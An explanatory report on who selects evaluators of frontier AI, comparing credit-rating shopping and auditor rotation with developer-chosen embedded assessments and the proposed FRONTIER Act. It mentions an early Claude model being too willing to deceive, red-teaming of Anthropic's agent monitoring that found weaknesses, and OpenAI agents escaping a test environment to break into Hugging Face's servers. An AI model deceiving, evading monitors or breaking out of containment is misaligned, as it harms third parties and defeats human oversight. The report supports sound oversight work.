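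Evidence that issuers shop for ratings is harder to interpret, because the ratings they reject usually stay secret. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) looked for indirect signs in slices of structured finance products, which are investments built from pools of loans. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Shopping would produce this pattern, since a single published rating may be the most favorable of several that the issuer sought.

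Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) that AAA slices of collateralised debt obligations, a complex structured product, defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had given them the top rating than when only one had. Pure shopping can't explain this, because two independent favourable ratings should be more reliable than one. They also found that an agency raised its rating above what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. They call this *catering*, meaning that agencies adjusted their ratings to win or keep business.

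The difference affects which remedy would work. Publishing every rating counters shopping but not catering. If agencies inflate their ratings to match a rival's, the published set will be complete but inflated. AI developers may already get similar reports from several evaluators. Their agreement is less reassuring if each evaluator knows the developer could send its next model to another.

Competition among agencies has also disappointed regulators who hoped it would improve ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined ratings by Moody's and S&P as a third large agency, Fitch, gained more business in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting default.

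The main confounder is that Fitch didn't enter industries at random. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the evidence and found that lasting differences between industries could explain the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. By contrast, *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that when S&P began rating American insurers alongside an established agency, it applied stricter standards, and stronger insurers sought its rating to stand out. A new evaluator can therefore raise standards if its clients benefit from being known to have passed a harder test. AI developers might benefit when they sell to cautious buyers such as banks or governments, but a developer that expects to fail the harder test would still avoid it.

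### The board that would have assigned raters

The closest that the United States has come to a lottery for evaluators was an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed it, and the Senate approved it by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. It covered structured finance products and would have worked like this:

1. The SEC would set up a board to assign rating agencies, with representatives of investors in the majority.
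2. Agencies would apply to join an eligible pool, and the board would judge whether they had the capacity and expertise.
3. An issuer that wanted a first rating would have to ask the board, which would choose an agency without considering the issuer's preference. The board could use a lottery, a rotation or another method.
4. The board would check how accurate the agencies' ratings turned out to be, and could take this into account in later assignments.

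An issuer could still buy more ratings afterwards, but investors could compare them with one from an agency the issuer hadn't picked. The equivalent for AI would let a developer keep its usual evaluators while a public body assigned one more.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with section 939F of the final act. This section gave the SEC up to two years to study the problem and required it to then create an assignment system if it considered one necessary or appropriate. Any such system had to prevent issuers from choosing their first rater, and the SEC had to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

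The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (December 2012) summarized the arguments for and against assigning agencies to rate products. Supporters said that assignment would remove the incentive to inflate ratings and give smaller agencies a chance to build a record. Opponents argued that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve its methods, and that a lottery might send a complex product to an agency that didn't understand it. They also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as endorsed by the government, when other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act were meant to reduce reliance on ratings.

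Accuracy was also hard to measure, because highly rated products seldom default in normal times. The board might have needed a whole economic cycle to tell whether an agency was accurate or just lucky. An AI assignment body would have even less evidence, because AI disasters are rarer than defaults.

The staff also considered an existing alternative, SEC rules that required an issuer of structured products to give other rating agencies the same information as the one it hired, so that they could publish their own ratings. Those agencies published very few, presumably because nobody paid them for the work. Equal access to information is therefore not enough to produce independent evaluations without funding.

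The report proposed a public discussion rather than an assignment system, and the SEC held that discussion in May 2013. In August 2014 the SEC adopted stricter rules on rating agencies' conflicts of interest but no system for assigning the agencies, and the board was never created. Nobody tried assignment, even as a pilot, so this history provides little evidence about whether it works.

The EU used rotation instead, but only for a small part of the market. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that most issuers should have to change rating agencies regularly. The final law, from 2013, applied this only to *re-securitisations*, products built from other structured products. An agency could rate new re-securitisations backed by the same seller's assets for at most four years, and then had to stop for as long as its contract had lasted, up to four years. Small agencies were exempt. Issuers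 had almost stopped creating re-securitisations after the crisis, so the rule produced little evidence about rotation. The same law requires issuers of structured products that want a rating to hire at least two agencies. This requirement is closer to the remedy in the credit rating model by Bolton and colleagues. Older EU rules also require each agency to rotate its individual analysts.

### Where the records and the experiments disagree

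These records support the Gujarat experiment's finding that payment and selection affect what evaluators report. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, and S&P raised its ratings when issuers began to pay. Because the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, the S&P record is useful additional evidence about payment. It doesn't provide evidence about random assignment, since S&P's clients always chose whether to hire it.

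The evidence conflicts most clearly on rotation. In the laboratory game by Dopuch and colleagues, rotation made auditors less willing to issue biased reports, but firm rotation in Italy brought no measurable gain and made audits worse in a new firm's first years. Italian auditors had to learn how each new company worked, which is rotation's largest drawback and was absent from the game. Italian companies also chose their next auditor, which weakened the benefit of rotation.

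The evidence on an evaluator's last term also conflicts. In Winn's experiment, auditors about to leave a client put in less effort, and the Dutch records show weak signs of the same. In Italy, departing firms worked as hard as before and their clients' accounts became more conservative. The auditors in the Italian and Chinese studies knew that a successor would soon examine their work, which may have kept them careful. An AI evaluator would have the same reason to be careful only if its successor could see its files and repeat some of its tests, which confidential contracts often make difficult.

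Van Elten's experiment suggested that a close relationship can help an auditor protect outsiders if the auditor has enough power. Medical device inspectors work for an agency with considerable power over manufacturers, yet recalls were more likely after repeat visits by the same inspector. The students in the experiment dealt with a new problem in every round, whereas an inspector who returns to a plant sees much the same equipment and paperwork and may stop looking closely. AI evaluators are probably somewhere in between, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't, but the developer's staff, safety procedures and explanations may hardly change.

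Time limits from these fields also need converting for AI. A five-year audit term covers five sets of annual accounts. If a developer releases a major model every few months, the same evaluator could test ten or more models in that time, so a limit on the number of consecutive models might control familiarity better than a limit in years. But it would use up the pool of eligible evaluators faster, and the Italian evidence suggests that each replacement would need several tests to become as good as the evaluator it replaced.

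## How evaluators of frontier AI have been chosen in practice

The record of how evaluators are assigned in advanced AI covers only a few years, whereas the records for auditors and inspectors span decades and several assignment rules. In nearly all AI cases, the developer decides which evaluators to let in. The developers' written safety policies allow this by letting each company judge when outside evaluation is appropriate or feasible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic and Google as promising such evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

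### Tests before a model's release

OpenAI has named evaluators for several of its models, so its choices are fairly easy to follow. OpenAI lists five for its 2025 model o3 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), which contains developers' answers to a questionnaire. The other entries in the table come from OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing and from NPR's reporting.

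| Model | Evaluator | What the evaluator examined | How the findings reached the public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | "Key risks" | OpenAI's system card, "where possible and relevant" | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 | METR | How long a task the model can complete alone | METR's report, after OpenAI's review | OpenAI |
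| GPT-5 | Irregular | Hacking | Irregular's report, after OpenAI's review | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | A panel of biology experts | How much the model could help a novice | OpenAI's system cards | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss | Outside reviewers | OpenAI's own method for estimating worst-case misuse | OpenAI's paper and system card | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | SecureBio disclosed its working conditions | NPR |

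OpenAI already divides its outside testing by specialism. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly work against the people in charge of them. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests hacking ability. METR covers autonomous work, and SecureBio covers biology. But OpenAI picks these specialists itself, and this arrangement leaves all three threats to independence in place.

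OpenAI also goes back to the same groups. METR and Irregular both tested o3 and then GPT-5, and Apollo reported on o1, an earlier model, before testing o3. OpenAI presents this continuity as a strength, citing "sustained relationships built on trusted access". Continuity saves evaluators from having to learn a developer's systems afresh each time, which was the main drawback of changing audit firms in Italy. But it also gives evaluators and developers time to grow familiar with each other, and nobody has set a limit on how long these relationships can last.

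OpenAI's offer of payment can take the form of money or of free use of its models, and the company doesn't list who accepts.

The review of gpt-oss shows why a developer might want outsiders to check its work instead of repeating it. Anyone can download gpt-oss and retrain it, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers can run such an experiment. OpenAI therefore gave outside reviewers several weeks to examine its methods and results and make recommendations. It changed the experiment in response to some of these and published its reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers still worked within OpenAI's framework, but readers can see some of the disagreements, which most system cards don't show.

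Evaluators chosen by the developer have sometimes been critical. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it was too willing to deceive. Anthropic kept working on the model before releasing it. This is good evidence that an invited evaluator can deliver bad news and that a developer can publish it. It is hard to tell from this case how often that happens, since softened findings rarely become public.

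### What government institutes add

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested both o3 and Claude Opus 4 before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they have a weaker renewal incentive than a firm that depends on developers' fees. They still have some incentive because, like METR, they rely on developers for early access to models.

Once anyone can download a model, a public institute can test it without the developer's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not invited it. This is about the closest known case to an evaluator that the developer didn't choose. It doesn't show how much the choice of evaluator matters, because no evaluator chosen by DeepSeek ran the same tests under the same conditions. As an American agency, CAISI may also have its own reasons to find fault with a Chinese competitor.

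In Gujarat, researchers could compare the same audit firms' reports on plants that had hired them and plants that hadn't. No similar comparison exists for AI. To measure the effect of developers' choices, someone would have to give the same unreleased model, with the same access and time, to one evaluator the developer picked and one it didn't. Without that comparison, the evaluators in the table could be as strict as evaluators chosen by lottery, or much more lenient.

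### One firm behind many hacking tests

Specialisation has a drawback even when everyone is honest. When few firms can do a certain kind of test, competing developers end up using the same one. Both Meta and Google disclosed incidents in 2026 that involved tests run by Irregular.

These disclosures don't show that Irregular is less careful than other evaluators. A firm that runs a large share of the industry's hacking tests will be involved in a large share of the incidents even if it makes no more mistakes per test than anyone else. Judging this fairly would require knowing how many tests each evaluator ran, how many went wrong, and who set up the systems involved, since developers often build part of the test environment themselves.

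The shared supplier still matters. Hacking tests carry more risk than a written exam because the model takes real actions on computers, and someone has to keep it off other people's. If one firm uses a similar set-up for several clients, a single flaw in it can affect all of them. Blind spots in what the firm measures can also affect every client, so reports on three developers' models would look like three separate pieces of evidence when they share most of their errors.

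Dropping the firm after an incident is also hard. In a large market, clients could switch to a rival while investigators worked out what had happened. But a developer that dropped its only experienced evaluator of hacking capabilities might have to use a weaker evaluator for its next model, or release the model with less outside testing.

### Paying for the test and choosing the score

The best-documented disputes about developers' influence concern public benchmarks, which measure ability or popularity more than safety. These disputes are useful here because outsiders could check some of the claims.

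Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known this.

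Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher publicly denied that the company had used the problems to develop o3, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

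In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. This score isn't directly comparable with the one OpenAI had announced, because OpenAI had used more computing power, the released model differed from the announced one, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but the episode does show how much a funder's access can damage trust, since nobody outside the two organisations could check a verbal promise.

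Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the highest of 27 versions' scores is a form of evaluator shopping, even with a single evaluator. If all the versions had been equally good, and chance errors in their scores were independent, this would have inflated the result by about 2*s* on average, where *s* is the typical error in one score. The real inflation was probably less than 2*s*, because the versions differed and some of the winner's lead would have been genuine. Chatbot Arena also collects thousands of votes per model, which keeps *s* small. Readers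 who saw only the published score still could not correct for the other 26.

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied that private testing was open to every developer, that it had published its policy, and that several of the paper's figures and simulations were wrong. Opening private testing to everyone addresses, at least in principle, the complaint that the site favoured large companies. But it doesn't remove the bias from picking the best of many scores, and a company that can afford to build 27 versions gains more from private testing than one that can afford two.

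Developers can rarely submit many versions of a model for safety testing and publish only the best score. A virology group with five days for testing, for example, would not have time to evaluate 27 versions. As tests become cheaper and more automatic, though, this method could work for safety scores too. A rule requiring developers to publish every result would then matter more than a rule on who runs the test.

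### The first evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested a model from outside, through the same kind of interface customers use. They couldn't examine how the developer used the model internally, or whether its staff would notice if the model misbehaved. Embedded assessments are meant to let evaluators examine both.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, in March 2026. Anthropic uses its own AI agents for some of its work, where they carry out long tasks with little supervision, and other software monitors them. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of that monitoring and, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Finding them required internal access, since even better test questions could not have revealed them through a public interface. However,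 one person could examine only a small part of the system in three weeks.

The second assessment came after a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, with help from Redwood Research. CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment for the work.

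The team consisted of two METR employees and a third researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. They started with two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

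The investigators described these limits in their report, so readers could discount its conclusions accordingly. Having an AI agent sort through another AI agent's records produces weak evidence, but with only six days, the investigators would otherwise have left most of the records unread. OpenAI invited them back, which suggests that it didn't simply want the visit to be over. The invitation also meant that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill while they were still investigating it.

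METR's report, published in late August, brought the scale of the incident to public attention. Although OpenAI had chosen METR as an evaluator, METR was not lenient.

### Anthropic hires a business partner

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

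Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced its first choice of evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, which is a large sum for the field. METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, though by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

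Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, citing the "importance and urgency" of the task. It said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", but has not said when it would make that change. Until it does, Accenture has a financial incentive to keep Anthropic as a client.

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a dedicated business group would help companies adopt it. For Accenture, *V* in the formula for the renewal incentive could therefore include this consulting business as well as the evaluation fees. A finding that Claude is unsafe could also deter customers from buying Claude projects from Accenture, even if Anthropic didn't hold the criticism against the firm.

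NPR asked both companies about this conflict. Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to the press releases, which don't mention it.

Accenture has some advantages over a small non-profit. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic. It can also hire quickly, in a field where METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers' systems too. If several evaluators examine the same parts of Anthropic and publish separately, a lenient report from one would be easier to spot.

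On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should require. They wanted evaluators that developers don't own or govern, that accept no reward tied to their findings, and that have no other significant commercial business with the developers, a condition Accenture would have difficulty meeting.

METR would meet the conditions more easily, and Anthropic said it was discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both may be right, since social ties can bias an evaluator even without payment. The two cases also suggest a practical drawback of letting developers choose their evaluators.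 Whomever Anthropic picks, opponents can treat the choice itself as evidence of bias, and the evaluator can't reply that a neutral party appointed it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a company gets much of its information from employees. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public in early October 2026. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

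Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said he had been told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next, but did not describe a similar conversation.

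OpenAI rejected this account. It said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say publicly what information they had mishandled. Thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

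Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reason to dismiss people who pass on secrets without permission, and privacy or legal concerns may stop it from giving details. The researchers invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns in writing. But both accounts include contact with an outside organisation.

An employee who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less to an evaluator, whatever OpenAI intended. The researchers said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This reluctance would weaken an evaluator's work however the evaluator was selected, because even choosing evaluators by lottery wouldn't make staff more willing to talk.

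The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to pull back from METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was still committed to embedded evaluators and agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The company said it was finalising contracts and would announce them within weeks.

### OpenAI's four assessors

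On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced contracts with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the work partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they may interview |
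| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

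Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research group, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, and can object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but they give OpenAI some choice over individual researchers, which a rule for assigning organisations wouldn't prevent. Even if a lottery had picked Transluce, OpenAI could have turned away the group's most sceptical researcher.

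Transluce can ask for more access during the test, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material. The safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce also plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This last term looks especially valuable. OpenAI can still narrow the test, but readers will be able to see that it did, and a developer might be more reluctant to refuse a request if the refusal will be published.

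Apollo Research negotiated similar terms with OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The rule on interviews is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and misunderstanding. Requests for confirmation also show the company what its employees have said, which could make them more cautious so soon after the dismissals.

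Goodfire's position differs from that of the other three. The company studies how models work internally, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. But an evaluator has a large stake in its relationship with a developer that might one day buy it, and work done mainly for the developer is closer to advice than to an outside check.

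### Whether the access matched the promise

Critics said these terms were much weaker than what Altman had promised in September. Transluce itself said its access was not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

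thezvi made a further objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That was the main purpose of embedded evaluators as Amodei had described them. An evaluator who examines one training run can report on that run, but not on whether managers overruled a warning about it.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models most important for judging safety claims. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires.

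That is a real advance on earlier testing. Apollo has four months on site, whereas SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. But the November programme fell short of what OpenAI had promised two months earlier, and OpenAI made every decision about what changed.

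The choice of METR is harder to explain as simple steering. METR's August report had embarrassed OpenAI, yet OpenAI engaged it again within three months. In the renewal model, *p*(harsh) was clearly not zero. One case under intense public attention can't show how high it usually is, though, and dropping METR just after the dismissals would have looked terrible. OpenAI did offer METR a smaller task than it had asked for. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including past incidents, and was given the largest training run. A developer could offer a smaller task to get a credible evaluator while limiting its findings, but a developer that honestly wanted to start small would do the same.

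By early December the dispute over scope had reached Apollo. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a report from EconoTimes, a small news site. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to conclude definitively whether OpenAI's models work against their developers. If that happens, Apollo can say so in its public reports.

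## What laws and standards say about who picks the evaluator

OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors itself, and no American law governed how it chose them. Since 2025, lawmakers and industry groups have written many rules on outside evaluation, but nearly all let the developer choose the evaluator. The rules differ more in who may act as an evaluator, who reads the report first, and whether a public official can order another one.

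The table compares the four most detailed sets of rules. The first two are parts of one bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the other two are from the European Union.

| Rules | Who selects | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Limit on terms | Who can order a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Developer, from licensed evaluators | Not stated, presumably the developer | Left to later regulations | None | A Commerce Department official |
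| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to results | A financial interest of either party in the other | None | No separate power |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Developer | Presumably the developer | Evaluators must be independent and external | None | The Commission, under Article 92 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | Experts must be independent of all AI providers | None on work with one developer | The Commission |

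*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) offers a scale for comparing such rules. A company that reviews itself gets a 0. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a 2, the score the paper gives most third-party audits of algorithms today. An auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets a 3. The licensed assessment in the American bill would probably get a 2 despite its strong access rights, while an Article 92 evaluation would get a 3.

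Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under test, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even a government-appointed evaluator would get a low grade if it used the developer's own model to analyse the developer's records. The American bill has no rule against this, although METR's investigators at OpenAI had to rely on AI agents for much of their reading.

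### A government licence, then the developer's choice

The FRONTIER Act's most demanding rule applies to "very large" developers, which over three years have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each must "retain" an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government, to assess continually whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate. Because the developer retains the IVO, it can choose any licensed one.

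A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft from June gave this job to the director of CAISI. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, staff qualifications, subcontractors, and how it will keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

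The bill would require the Under Secretary to define independence in regulations within 180 days. Those regulations would have to make IVOs disclose their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But the bill doesn't list any forbidden relationships, so Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and also helps companies adopt them, might get a licence from one Under Secretary and not from another.

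The yearly compliance audit applies to more companies, starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. The auditor needs no licence, and checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. This part of the bill bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the results. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a large joint business project would count. The section on IVOs doesn't ban results-based pay, which seems an odd omission, since the IVO makes the more important judgement.

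An IVO may hand parts of an assessment to specialists, such as a virology group, but it remains responsible for the whole. The specialists must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO chooses them, which puts the choice one step further from the developer. However, the IVO names its proposed subcontractors when it applies for a licence, and a developer that learns which specialists each IVO uses could still choose the IVO with the most lenient specialists.

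The bill does more about reports. An IVO must send one to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the government would have the original wording before the developer could ask for changes. The IVO must also describe any significant limits on its access, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If officials think a redaction removes too much, the Under Secretary can read the full report and decide whether the bill allows the redaction.

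The bill as introduced in July doesn't require rotation, limit how long an IVO can serve one developer, set a rule for assigning IVOs, or restrict a developer's right to replace an IVO between reports. The Under Secretary could perhaps add a term limit through the conflict rules, which are meant to ensure "adequate independence". Assignment by lottery would be harder to add by regulation, because the bill requires the developer to hire the IVO.

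### When the licence is worth more than the client

The bill addresses the renewal incentive mainly by threatening IVOs with the loss of their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. An IVO that expects a problem to come to light therefore has a reason to report it.

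Suppose an IVO has *n* similar clients, each worth *V* in future work. By softening a report, it improves its chance of keeping one client, but it risks losing all of them along with the licence. If *r* is the probability that the softened report leads to revocation, softening pays roughly when

*p*(mild) − *p*(harsh) > *r* × *n*

If a mild report raises the chance of re-engagement by 40 percentage points, as in the earlier example, an IVO with five clients has no reason to soften its report once the risk of revocation exceeds 8%. For an IVO with only one client, that threshold is about 40%.

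This suggests revocation would work best on evaluators with many clients. The bill covers only a few very large developers, so most IVOs would have few clients. The risk of revocation may also be low, because a danger the IVO missed can stay hidden for years. The bill sets no expiry date for licences, so an IVO wouldn't routinely have to show again that it qualifies.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since one large claim could bankrupt a small non-profit, but this immunity would also protect careless evaluators.

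### Who could order a second opinion

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings, check whether the developer has fixed a problem, or follow up an incident. The Under Secretary could either tell the developer to obtain the assessment, which would presumably let the developer choose who does it, or tell "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report.

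That second form might allow the Under Secretary to name an IVO that the developer hadn't hired. If so, this would be the only place in the bill where a public official assigns an evaluator, but the wording is too brief to be sure. It doesn't require the second IVO to be different from the first or specify who would pay.

Even occasional checks could make a difference, as they seemed to in Gujarat, because they raise *r* in the formula above.

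But a second opinion is worth less if both evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling for this. If the errors of any two auditors have correlation *ρ*, then *n* auditors are worth

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of one half, two auditors are worth 1.33, and no number of auditors is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to AI auditors that share components, but the arithmetic is the same for human teams that rely on the same benchmarks. An Under Secretary who wants a useful check should therefore pick an IVO with different methods, and not just a different name.

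Under the bill, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on the IVO market. The report would cover the number of IVOs, their capacity, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are from the AI industry. It would also recommend changes, so Congress could let developers choose freely at first and add rotation or assignment later. To detect shopping, the office would need to compare the findings of different IVOs and track which developers switched after a harsh report, but the bill doesn't specifically ask for either.

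### The bill's status at the end of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December as part of a larger package. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

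Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Ten days later she had not released the full text, so the July version is the latest that anyone can check for a rule on assigning evaluators.

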